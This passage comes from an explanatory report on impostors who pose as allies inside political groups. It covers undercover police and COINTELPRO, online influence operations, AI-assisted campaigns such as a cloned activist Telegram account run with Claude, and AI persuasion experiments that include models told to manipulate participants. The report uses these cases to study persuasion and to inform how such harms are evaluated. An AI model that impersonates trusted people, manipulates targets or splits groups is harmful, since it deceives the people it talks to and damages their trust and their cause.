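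The Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Tranche 1 Interim Report* (2023), its latest published findings, covers roughly the squad's first 14 years. The inquiry's chairman, the retired judge Sir John Mitting, found that the tactics weren't justified and that the police should have closed the unit early on. The Morning Star, a left-wing newspaper, reported that he considered only three of the hundreds of groups officers spied on in that period to be legitimate targets.

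A police officer who infiltrated socialist and antifascist groups in the early 2000s deceived a woman into a relationship and lived with her for two years, according to the Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *UCPI Daily Reports* (2026). AI persuasion experiments usually last a few minutes, so they can't measure the trust that develops over such a long relationship.

Most of the documented work was gathering information. Brian, who works with campaigners, writes that only a few of the thousands of published police reports were relevant to public order, and that most described ordinary meetings. So even in a large infiltration program, provocation may be a small part of what infiltrators do.

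The claims about provocation are still allegations. In *Spycops Survivors' Damning Report on State's Bid to Stop Inquiry* (2026), campaigners say the inquiry has heard evidence about officers acting as agents provocateurs. Heron's *How Undercover Police Targeted Britain's Socialist Parties* (2026) outlines a statement, filed on behalf of the Stop the War Coalition and several activists, alleging that police disrupted groups from within. Probably the most serious accusation is that an undercover officer posing as an animal rights activist planted an incendiary device in a department store in 1987. The MP Caroline Lucas raised it in Parliament in 2012, and the officer denied it. The police units said they existed to prevent serious disorder, subversion and threats to the public.

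Some of these disputes may never be officially resolved. Mitting plans to publish a second interim report in 2027 and then retire. The inquiry hasn't yet examined the National Public Order Intelligence Unit, a newer police unit that also placed officers in political groups. In July 2026 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, opened a consultation, *Future of the Undercover Policing Inquiry* (2026), on the structure and scope of the inquiry's remaining work. According to the Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance, the options include a narrower inquiry and one without the power to compel witnesses, and ministers will decide early in 2027. The campaigners call this a cover-up and point out that the Home Office is under investigation for authorising and funding the units.

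### Why the files can't give an effect size

The FBI's own figures don't give a reliable success rate. Field offices reported results for 527 of the 2,370 approved actions, or 22%. However, headquarters had told them to claim credit when they were unsure whether an action had caused a result, and agents who reported good results often received a commendation or an award. This would make 22% too high, but it could also be too low, because offices couldn't report quarrels that no informant heard.

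Even the effects of single incidents are uncertain. In *COINTELPRO*, the committee's staff wrote that the FBI's San Diego office had sent Karenga a critical article from the Panthers' newspaper, and that the office reported that this led to an assault on a Panther newspaper seller. In their report on the Panthers, the staff described what seems to be the same mailing, but wrote that nothing in the FBI's files indicated whether it caused any violence. With this much uncertainty about one mailing, there is little hope of adding up the effects of thousands of actions.

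Nobody knows what the groups would have done if the FBI had left them alone. On 27 March 1969, the San Diego office learned that the local Panther leader had promised not to hold a grudge against Karenga's group over two killings in Los Angeles. The same day, it asked headquarters for permission to send more cartoons. It posted them about a week later, shortly after learning that members of the two groups were meeting to talk out their differences. On 4 April the groups clashed in a park, and the head of the office credited the cartoons.

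The timing makes it plausible that the cartoons helped end the truce. But the FBI sent the cartoons only after the two killings, and its officials had already described the feud as gang warfare in November 1968. The FBI looked for existing rifts, which often get worse without any help. To estimate what the cartoons added, a researcher would need similar feuds that the FBI didn't touch. In September 1969 the San Diego office took pride in the unrest but conceded that it couldn't credit any specific action of its own with the violence.

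These groups were under other pressures besides the forged messages. The Panthers faced wiretaps, informants, police raids and arrests at the same time. *The Invisibilities of Social Control* (Deflem, 1992) explains Marx's argument that police can increase rule-breaking without intending to, for example when tougher enforcement provokes more of it. A group that becomes more extreme after an infiltrator arrives might therefore be reacting to the raids. Movements also have internal quarrels, and Marx's *External Efforts to Damage or Facilitate Social Movements* (1979) describes movements as the product of both internal and external forces.

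The known cases aren't a random sample. Marx (1984), in *Notes On The Discovery, Collection, And Assessment Of Hidden And Dirty Data*, listed accidents and whistle-blowing among the ways hidden conduct comes to light. A dramatic failure or a participant's guilty conscience can expose an operation, whereas a provocateur who quietly split a group may never have raised suspicion. Many operations that achieved nothing must also have gone unnoticed, so it isn't clear whether the exposed cases make provocateurs look more or less effective than they were.

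Better files still wouldn't show how much the false membership added, because the FBI had no reason to send comparable people the same letter without an insider's name on it. The files do provide a list of outcomes that few persuasion studies measure, such as whether members want to expel someone or suspect that person of being an informer. Investigators have since found more cases of this kind in state-run online operations, but these cases have many of the same problems.

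### What extremity costs a movement

Rob might persuade Nadia's group to block the road outside the council offices. Experiments on protest give two answers that seem to conflict about whether this would hurt the campaign to save the pool.

*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on extreme protest, defined as actions that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site. The movements included animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion campaigns, and the extreme actions included blocking highways and vandalising property. Participants supported a movement less when it used the more extreme actions. In five of the six experiments, these actions also reduced participants' support for the cause itself, largely regardless of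 their earlier views on the issue.

The researchers found that people saw the extreme actions as immoral, felt less emotionally connected to the movement and identified with it less, which reduced their support. So extreme actions could make Nadia's group lose the sympathy of people who want to keep the pool but don't want to be associated with a blockade.

Activists may not realise that extreme tactics can reduce popular support. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, an earlier version of the work, found that self-identified activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed these would win popular support. A provocateur could exploit this mistake without inventing an argument. PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020) also quotes the researchers as noting that a few dissidents can incite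 others in a movement that had planned to avoid extreme behaviour. The researchers meant sincere dissidents, but a false member could presumably do the same.

One objection is that the experiments showed everyone a protest, while in real life most people never hear about a quiet one. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, argues that the extra attention could make up for a weaker effect on each person who sees the protest. If 1,000 people hear about a peaceful march and it wins over 5% of them, the campaign gains 50 supporters. If 50,000 people hear about a blockade and it wins over 1%, the campaign gains 500. But the extra attention helps only if the blockade wins people over. If it puts off 1% of them instead, the campaign loses 500 supporters. The experiments also covered a limited set of movements, and a psychologist quoted by the Stanford Social Innovation Review expected further research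 in other cultural and political contexts.

In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. They described a moderate faction in the same way to everyone and varied the description of a more radical faction. People supported the moderates more when the radical faction used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect. The contrast with radical tactics made the moderates seem less radical, so people identified with them more.

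Two researchers worked on both papers, and the results are compatible. The 2020 experiments measured support for the movement that used the extreme tactics, while the 2022 experiments measured support for a different faction that hadn't used them. The effect on support therefore depends largely on whether the public sees one group or two. If Nadia's group blocks the road in its own name, it will probably lose support. If the members who want a blockade leave and form their own group, those who stay might gain support.

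Rob's operator might therefore unintentionally help to save the pool, because splitting the group could make its moderates look reasonable to everyone else in town. The group would still have lost members and friendships, and Nadia would still have acted on a false belief about who was advising her. The protest experiments didn't measure these harms, because they surveyed outside observers about a movement and didn't follow its members.

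A movement needs more than popular support. Feinberg and colleagues cite earlier research finding that extreme protest can pressure institutions and raise awareness. A group that has given up on public opinion might knowingly accept losing public support, and that would be a legitimate choice for its members.

Evaluators therefore need evidence about how the public reacts to a particular cause and its tactics before they treat a push towards the extreme as harmful to that cause. They also have to specify whether they are measuring harm to Nadia, to her group or to the campaign for the pool, because the same push can damage one and help another. The strongest reasons for treating Rob as harmful are that he deceives Nadia and damages the members' trust in each other, since these harms depend least on public opinion.

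## What investigations of online operations posing as allies show

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion through false identities or concealed sponsorship. The FBI forged its letters one at a time, but online a single office can run hundreds of accounts that pose as group members. The posts leave records, so investigators can often work out whom an operation imitated and how far its messages spread. Very few studies have checked whether such an operation changed people's attitudes, and the two best known found no measurable change.

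### The Internet Research Agency

The best-studied operation belonged to the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg funded by the Russian businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. Its staff posed as Americans on social media before and after the 2016 presidential election.

Arif, Stewart and Starbird (2018), in *Acting the Part*, looked for the agency's accounts in 2016 Twitter conversations about the Black Lives Matter movement. They mapped who retweeted whom and found two camps, for and against the movement, that rarely shared each other's posts. The agency had accounts in both. They then studied 29 of these accounts closely and concluded that the agency was trying to deepen the disagreement. That goal didn't require either camp to win, so the accounts could post among people who already agreed with them.

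Some accounts also tried to change what people did. According to the 2018 US indictment of the agency, Instagram accounts posing as Black activists urged their followers, shortly before the election, to vote for a minor-party candidate or not to vote. A follower could have stayed at home on election day without changing any opinion about policing. In May 2016, two of the agency's Facebook pages, one for proud Texans and one for Muslims, called opposing demonstrations outside an Islamic centre in Houston at the same time, and real people turned up to both.

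In *Black Trolls Matter*, Freelon, Bossetta and colleagues (2020) analysed 5.2 million of the agency's tweets to see which false identities drew the most engagement, such as likes and retweets. Posing as a Black activist predicted engagement better than anything else they examined. They could see this only after separating the accounts posing as Black activists from the agency's other left-leaning accounts. An evaluation that tested only one "liberal" persona could likewise miss a large difference between left-leaning personas.

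This isn't clean evidence that the identity itself attracted people, because the agency didn't assign identities at random, and accounts with different identities posted about different things. Munger's Twitter experiment was tiny by comparison, but it is much better evidence on that question because its accounts differed only in apparent race and number of followers. People also like and share posts they already agree with, so engagement may show only that an account reached people who shared its views.

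### Looking for changed minds

To learn whether the agency changed anyone's attitudes, researchers needed to know both what people thought and which of its posts they had encountered.

Bail and colleagues (2020) studied 1,239 Republican and Democratic Twitter users in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes and behaviors of American Twitter users in late 2017*. They surveyed the users twice, a month apart, and combined the answers with non-public data from Twitter about the agency's accounts. They found no evidence that interacting with the accounts substantially changed any of six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. The users who interacted with the accounts tended to be very interested in politics, to use Twitter heavily and to be surrounded by like-minded people. The researchers suggested that the agency might have failed to sow discord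 because it mostly reached people who were already highly polarized.

A same-side persuader would be expected to meet these people, and they have little room to move on an ordinary scale. The measures also concerned divisions between the parties, so a Democrat who came to despise other Democrats could have shown no change.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the 2016 campaign in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They linked repeated surveys of 1,496 Americans to the posts that could have appeared in their Twitter feeds. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the agency's posts and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. Posts from politicians and domestic news media vastly outnumbered the agency's.

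Exposure was also very uneven, with 1% of users, or about 15 people in this sample, accounting for 70% of it. The study can therefore show that the typical user was barely exposed and didn't noticeably change, but it provides very little information about the few who saw a great deal.

The most exposed users were strong Republicans, which seems to conflict with the success of the agency's Black activist accounts. But the studies differed in what they measured. Freelon and colleagues counted reactions to the agency's tweets from anyone on Twitter, while Eady and colleagues measured what a sample of the public could have seen. A general sample contains few people who follow Black activists closely, so it is poorly suited to detecting an effect on them.

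Neither study could randomly assign people to meet a false ally. Both relied on comparing people who had encountered the agency with people who hadn't, and such comparisons have trouble with small effects. Suppose an invented study follows 1,200 people, of whom 40 interact with false allies, and that the standard deviation of changes in their ratings between surveys is 15 points. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the comparison, is then

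15 × √(1/40 + 1/1,160) ≈ 2.4 points

and the study would need a true effect of about 7 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The two own-party chatbots in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one agreeable and one not, differed by only about 3 points in their effect on affective polarization. A study like the invented one would probably miss a difference of that size.

So the agency's Twitter accounts probably didn't change American opinion as a whole by much. The studies are far weaker evidence about how someone who persistently poses as an ally affects a small group, and they don't cover the agency's work on Facebook and Instagram.

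### Posing as ordinary supporters

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, accounts linked to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China operation, posed as American voters on X. Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, describes three sets of these accounts in *The #Americans - Season 2* (October 2026). They posted divisive political content and questioned whether American elections were legitimate.

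Much of the imitation was poor. One account had previously covered Philippine culture and had more than 200,000 followers, most of them probably gained during that time. It posted for and against Trump and supported the American Communist Party. One of four other accounts that promoted a conservative persona called Josiah Taylor had previously focused on the war in Gaza. Most engagement came from accounts within each network. Graphika found one exception, an account with 13,700 followers that regularly drew reactions from real users as well as fake ones.

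An account that changes sides can't build a reputation as a loyal member, though it can still annoy people. Rob's influence depends on Nadia having seen him turn up for the pool week after week. These accounts therefore provide little evidence about how well a consistent impostor would do.

A more consistent set of false allies appeared on the American right. The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026) reported on AI-generated people apparently aimed at conservative voters. Neither the journalists nor the researchers they consulted found similar networks on the left. According to The Star's *Fervent and fake* (2026), one such Instagram account, which showed a lifelike female soldier posing with Trump, gained nearly a million followers before it was suspended. The avatars spoke as members of their audience's side and pushed in the direction it already leaned.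 But they promoted a politician whom most of that audience presumably supported, which is different from turning supporters against their own moderates.

In Kenya, one person used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write tweets in batches of 50 that were meant to look like spontaneous comments from ordinary citizens. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that many of the tweets praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, while others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart. That claim could weaken the coalition if its members believed it, but the tweets don't seem to have reached any real people.

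Operators in China tried something closer to what Rob does. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group that used ChatGPT to write posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. They posed as Americans from various backgrounds, linked to genuine news stories, and joined an argument that many real Americans were already making. The group also posed as Chinese immigrants in the US, including students, mothers and clerks. In these roles, they wrote to a YouTuber to encourage a former Chinese police officer, also living in the US, to speak out about American failures.

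Here, people who seemed to be fellow immigrants tried to steer one critic. OpenAI considered the tactic new. It found that the operation had gained little authentic engagement overall, but we can't tell from this whether the messages influenced the former officer. Someone would have to ask him, or compare what he said before and after he heard about them.

### Borrowing a real person

Some operators skip the work of inventing a member and take over the identity of a real person.

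The case most like Rob's is in Anthropic's September report. People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, cloned a real activist's Telegram account. They had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to copy his writing style, then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

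The wider operation attacked both the Iranian government and monarchists, who also oppose that government. It spread a fabricated video about a member of the Pahlavi family, Iran's former royal family, and Anthropic concluded that the content was designed to strengthen the MEK's position within the opposition. If Iranians who want a new government count as one group, the operation was trying to divide that group. The impersonated activist had real relationships, and therefore the kind of standing that Munger's white accounts with few followers lacked.

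Anthropic reports that the operators compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people from about 52,000 archived messages and sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. It has no measurements of what the contacts believed before or after the conversations, so the evidence does not show whether they were persuaded.

In *Stolen Faces*, Bridgman, Chan and colleagues (2026) traced an operation of 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that took videos of real influencers, some of them Canadian, and altered their voices and lip movements. The accounts used the influencers' faces but lacked their relationships with followers. One American woman who had talked about dating as a Christian appeared months later to be discussing tariffs and Alberta's referendum. The accounts posted 3,201 videos, mostly about Canada, between 7 August and 4 November 2026.

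The content set Canadians against the United States, their own government and each other, and the operators didn't keep their characters consistent. In one video, a character with a borrowed face said that Canada's economy was collapsing, and in another, the same character said that the country was building a future beyond the United States. These characters look less like false members of a particular camp than familiar faces used for whatever script came next. Bridgman and colleagues found that someone outside North America was almost certainly running the network, but couldn't establish its purpose, and the network had no visible way of making money.

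### Borrowing the authority of an outsider

Other operations persuaded through apparent independence. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers one from Russia and one from Iran.

The Russian operation controlled a research centre that supposedly studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre recruited local people who did genuine research and apparently did not know who was behind it. OpenAI found possible connections to an organisation described as a successor to Prigozhin's influence operations. The employees would have passed a check on whether they were real people with honest intentions, even though a hidden sponsor was directing their work.

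Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes an operation whose main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation. In one episode, the operators said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist who is a sensitive subject in Poland. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The episode exploited a dispute between Ukraine and Poland, which are on the same side against Russia, and the apparent speaker was a neutral official body.

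The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles about the conflict between the US and Iran. One of the seven posted in the community section of Daily Kos, a website for American liberals, where readers might well have taken the writer for a fellow liberal. The rest of the operation relied on the reputation of the publications that ran the articles. In a pro-Awami League operation in Bangladesh, one person used Claude to invent news stories for rural supporters of the party, which is now in opposition. The stories attacked the party's rivals and pushed readers further in the direction they already leaned, but they too relied on the credibility of news. Anthropic found no sign that the party was involved.

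The operations varied most in who seemed to be speaking and in what their investigators could show about reach:

| Operation | Apparent speaker | Main push | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-China accounts on X | American voters | Distrust of elections, hostility between parties | Mostly their own network, with one exception |
| Canadian trade-war videos | Real influencers | Hostility to the US, the government and other Canadians | 22.1 million plays |
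| Kenyan tweets | Ordinary citizens | Praise for a minister, doubts about the opposition | No real audience found |
| Cloned Telegram account | A known activist | Support for one opposition group over its rivals | Private conversations with his contacts |
| Bangladeshi fake news | News broadcasts | Hostility to a party's opponents | Matching videos on several channels |
| Russian research centre | Independent experts and officials | Hostility to Ukraine | Press coverage and official denials |
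| Iranian journalists | Independent writers | A line on the US–Iran conflict | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |

Most of these operations promoted a particular position or stirred up hostility towards another side. Only the Telegram case clearly combined a trusted insider, private conversation and an attack on rivals within the same broad movement.

### What AI contributed

AI mostly made familiar work easier. In the Russian research-centre operation, the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI found both of its October cases strikingly similar to complex operations from before AI. The Kenyan operator personally chose the topics and arguments, and used Claude to produce more text and make it sound natural.

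*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) also found an emphasis on volume. It reports that generative AI has increased the speed and scale of production in influence operations, whereas researchers had expected it to make them more sophisticated. The Canadian network grew from three active accounts posting two videos a day to 157 accounts posting 108. In Bangladesh, one person's automated system produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories with little supervision.

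Better language matters more for a false member than for most propagandists, because small mistakes give an outsider away. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranian writers sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. In a surveillance case, Anthropic also found an operator using Claude to write posts in four languages for personas that would appear to support or oppose Iran's government. The Internet Research Agency also ran accounts in both camps, but it used an office full of staff to write them. Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage.

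The cloned Telegram account is a bigger change. An AI system answered people individually in the voice of someone they trusted, and it could adapt to what each person wrote. These exchanges are much closer than a batch of 50 tweets to the conversations that AI persuasion experiments test.

### Why views aren't changed minds

The Canadian videos were played 22.1 million times, an average of about 6,900 plays each. A fabricated story about a 48-hour ultimatum from Trump accounted for 5.1 million of those plays, or almost a quarter. On TikTok, the network had only 16,055 followers registered in Canada.

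A play doesn't show that anyone believed the video or even watched it to the end, and one person can account for several plays. Large audiences are also not new. One TikTok video from Spamouflage's 2024 campaign had 1.5 million views (Michigan Public, 2024), though Graphika had described the operation as having little impact a few years earlier (Axios, *Chinese-linked online network is stoking U.S. political divisions*, 2024).

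Operators can also fake view counts. A commercial platform that targeted Malaysian voters let its users set how many artificial views an account should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views in support of the prime minister. The platform's dashboards showed millions of views for a senior official, but Anthropic couldn't verify those figures.

Operators' accounts of their own success are no more reliable. OpenAI caught the Russian operators taking credit for events they had nothing to do with. FBI field offices had similar reasons to exaggerate half a century earlier, since they too were writing reports to impress their superiors.

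Both AI companies rate operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation's content spreads. A campaign that stays on one platform without reaching real communities is in Category One. OpenAI put the Russian research centre in Category Five, the highest rating it had given. It put the Iranian articles in Category Four and the same operators' social media comments in Category Two. Among the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed, those that got material into real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

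The scale helps decide which public campaigns deserve attention, but it's a poor guide to someone like Rob. He could split Nadia's group chat, which might have 40 members, without one message leaving the chat, and the operation would still get the lowest rating. Anthropic put the MEK-linked operation in Category Two, mostly because of where its public material appeared. The rating would have been the same whether the private conversations were highly effective or useless.

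Researchers still disagree about whether these campaigns move opinion. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. The sceptics' best evidence is the pair of Internet Research Agency studies and the many operations that hardly anyone noticed. But those studies would have missed small or concentrated effects, and they predate operations in which an AI system talks to people one at a time. The sceptics have the better case on mass posting by strangers, but there is hardly any field evidence on private conversations with an apparent friend.

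Some operations may not need to change opinions. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) interviewed Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren about a study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spreads fabricated stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Such campaigns often aim to change what people talk about, so the researchers tracked the stories through social media and into Google searches.

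Nadia's group could suffer from this too. If Rob gets the members to spend every meeting arguing about who is a sell-out, they have less time to work on saving the pool, even if nobody's opinion of the moderates changes. Few opinion surveys would detect this shift in attention, but an evaluation could measure it by recording what members choose to discuss or look up after talking with the persuader.

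### Which operations get caught

Investigators often find operations through the operators' mistakes. Graphika noticed that the accounts posing as Americans used the wide punctuation marks typical of Chinese-language keyboards. Bridgman and colleagues connected the Canadian accounts partly through shared captions and typos. A careful operator would leave fewer of these clues, and a language model can remove many of them, so the known cases probably overrepresent poor imitators.

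This makes it risky to conclude from the side-switching accounts that online impostors are generally ineffective. It is equally risky to assume that many highly effective ones remain hidden, since failures go unnoticed online, as they did in the FBI's day.

Platforms also miss much of this content. TikTok automatically labeled only 4% of the videos made from real creators' footage as AI-generated. All 293 accounts were still active on 11 November 2026, the day before the report on them came out. TikTok then said it had taken down accounts associated with the network, according to CTV News' *TikTok says it has taken down deepfake videos spreading trade falsehoods* (2026).

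AI companies, by contrast, can read what operators ask their models to do, including plans that never become public posts, but they usually can't see how the targets respond. They also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they aren't typical misuse. These cases therefore can't show how common false allies are, or how often AI systems pose as one successfully.

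Operators can avoid the companies by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers. OpenAI reports that the strategy behind some of China's covert operations emphasises this approach. Anthropic learned about the cloned activist because the people impersonating him used Claude. If they had run a model on their own computers, his contacts might have been the only people who could have noticed.

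## What current AI persuasion tests with human participants record

Experiments with volunteers can measure what people believe before and after an attempt to persuade them, which investigators who expose online operations can rarely do. The largest experiments leave little doubt that a chatbot can move political opinions by several points in one conversation. The chatbots were identified as AI, and most of the main results either combine supporters and opponents of the chatbot's position or cover only opponents. Two research teams also reported separately on people who already agreed. Chatbots pushed some of them further, by amounts that depended heavily on the subject and the question. None of the experiments measured whether participants had turned against moderates on their own side.

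The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about political issues. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), models argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, investments and food supplements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared models against campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 participants. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may have larger effects.

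### Equal scores, opposite effects

Suppose researchers test two models, A and B, on people who rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Half of each sample starts as opponents at 30, and half as supporters at 80. Both models argue for full agreement. Model A moves only the opponents up by 8 points, while Model B moves only the supporters up by the same amount.

Each model has a signed shift of +4, because half of its participants moved by 8 points and half didn't move. Model A moved opponents from 20 points away from the midpoint to 12, so average extremity fell by 4. Model B moved supporters from 30 points away to 38, so average extremity rose by 4. The two halves of the sample started 50 points apart and ended 42 points apart after talking with A and 58 after talking with B.

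Other ways of scoring the same results give other answers:

| Way of scoring | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed shift, everyone | +4 | +4 |
| Change in extremity, everyone | −4 | +4 |
| Signed shift, opponents only | +8 | 0 |
| Signed shift, supporters only | 0 | +8 |
| Share of people who cross the midpoint | 0% | 0% |
| Share of supporters who move at least halfway to 100 | 0% | 0% |

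A lab that tested only opponents would conclude that A is persuasive and B is harmless. A lab that counted only people who switched sides would find no effect from either model. So would a lab that counted supporters only if they moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, because a supporter who started at 80 would have to reach 90. In a real sample, people start at many different points and some would pass these thresholds, but the score would still leave out most of the movement.

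Each of these rules except the change in extremity appears in at least one of the four studies.

### Who speaks, to whom and in which direction

None of the four teams gave its chatbot a political identity or a place in the participant's group. The consent form in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* stated that participants might talk with an AI model. Akbulut and colleagues told people in the investment and supplement studies that they were trying out an AI-driven platform. Participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Experiments that give a chatbot a party identity are a separate, newer line of work.

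Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models eight strategies. The one closest to a group cue told the model to show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agreed with the stance. A chatbot can do this from outside the group, just as a pollster could tell Nadia what her neighbours think, whereas Rob's influence comes from seeming to be one of those neighbours.

It is hard to say whether openness makes the measured effects too small or too large. People may discount a machine that they know is trying to persuade them. But a referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) pointed out in the published reviews that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would keep up such demanding political conversations outside a survey. A false member doesn't need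 Nadia to seek out a long conversation, because she already reads the group chat.

Three studies include people who heard a model argue for the side they already favoured. In their election experiments, Lin and colleagues assigned the model's candidate at random, so many participants heard a case for the candidate they already preferred. Hackenburg and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues also had their models argue for a set stance, whatever the participant thought. The direction of the argument is therefore less of a gap in the tests than headlines suggest. Science News' report on the election experiments, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, led with voters moving towards the candidate they liked less.

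Chen and colleagues did this only in their first experiment, where every model argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, or against raising the minimum wage. In the second experiment, the model always took the side opposite to the participant's. Lin and colleagues did something similar in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. People with moderate views talked with a model arguing for or against the measure, while people with strong views only talked with one arguing against their position. As a result, no model argued for the measure to its strong supporters, the participants who most resemble Nadia.

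| Study | Apparent speaker | Starting views | Direction of the push | Main measures | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | An AI model | Any | Towards an assigned stance | Agreement from 0 to 100 | No persuasive conversation |
| Lin and colleagues, elections | An AI model | Supporters of either candidate | Towards either candidate, at random | Preference, likelihood of voting, choice of candidate | A model arguing for the other candidate |
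| Akbulut and colleagues | An AI model | Any | Towards either option, at random | Switching sides or moving halfway to the end of the scale | One-sided cards |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | A chatbot | Any | The same for everyone on an issue | Support or no support | An unrelated video or a blank page, and an advertisement on immigration |
| Chen and colleagues, second experiment | A chatbot | Supporters and opponents | Always against the participant | Support or no support | No political persuasion |

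The studies use different comparison groups, so their results measure different things. In the election experiments, the main comparison is between two models persuading in opposite directions, so it combines the effects of both. Chen and colleagues tested whether a chatbot persuades better than ordinary campaigning. On immigration, chatbots raised the share of participants who supported the policy by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas in a typical conversation the chatbot wrote more than 600 words, so some of the advantage may come from the extra time and material.

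The minimum wage comparison is weaker because Chen and colleagues took their figure for human persuasion from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples. They did this because a technical fault had replaced the human video with a blank page.

### What happened to people who already agreed

Akbulut and colleagues provide the clearest figures because they scored supporters and opponents separately. Opponents counted as persuaded if they crossed the midpoint to the model's side. Supporters counted as strengthened if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80 or 96 to 98. This rule allows for supporters with little room to move, but it counts a 2-point change and a 20-point change as the same success.

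On public policy, 371 supporters strengthened their view after talking with a model that the researchers had told to use manipulative tactics, and 289 didn't, which gives odds of 1.28. In the comparison group, who read one-sided cards, 312 strengthened their view and 354 didn't, which gives odds of 0.88. The ratio of these odds is 1.46. A ratio of 1 would mean that talking with the model worked no better than reading the cards.

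The researchers also tested a model that had the same hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. They told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The odds ratios for both versions were:

| Subject | Supporters, told to manipulate | Supporters, given only a goal | Opponents, told to manipulate | Opponents, given only a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 1.46 | 1.39 | 2.10 | 1.83 |
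| Investments | 4.76 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 3.05 |
| Supplements | 1.04 | 0.73 | 1.42 | 0.79 |

The policy results are the most relevant to Nadia. Among supporters, 56% strengthened their view after talking to the manipulative model and 55% after talking to the other model, compared with 47% after reading the cards. Roughly one more supporter in 11 therefore crossed the threshold for a strengthened view after a conversation than after the cards. The instruction to manipulate made no detectable difference to supporters of a policy, which suggests that ordinary one-sided argument produced most of the effect.

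Almost half of the supporters (47%) moved at least halfway to the end of the scale after reading a few cards that agreed with them. Some of this movement is probably the usual variation when people answer twice, but we can't tell how much without a group that read nothing. If the cards pushed people towards the end of the scale, the conversation's full effect on supporters was larger than the odds ratios indicate.

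The investment figures look dramatic partly because the cards had so little effect. Only 17% of people who already leaned towards a fund strengthened that preference after reading the cards, compared with 49% after talking with the manipulative model. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details. Among people who already leaned towards a supplement, those who talked with the model that had only a goal were less likely to strengthen their preference than those who read the cards. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less helpful on this subject.

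Akbulut and colleagues included people who started at exactly 50 in their groups of supporters, although those people had no side. Preferring a fund or a sleeping tablet also doesn't give people fellow members to impress or moderates to resent.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how likely they were to vote, from 0 to 100, and gave the models different instructions for supporters and opponents. Harris supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.37 points higher after talking with a pro-Harris model, and Trump supporters rated theirs 2.64 points higher after talking with a pro-Trump model. Neither model significantly changed how likely the other candidate's supporters said they were to vote. By contrast, the models changed preferences between the candidates mostly among people on the other side.

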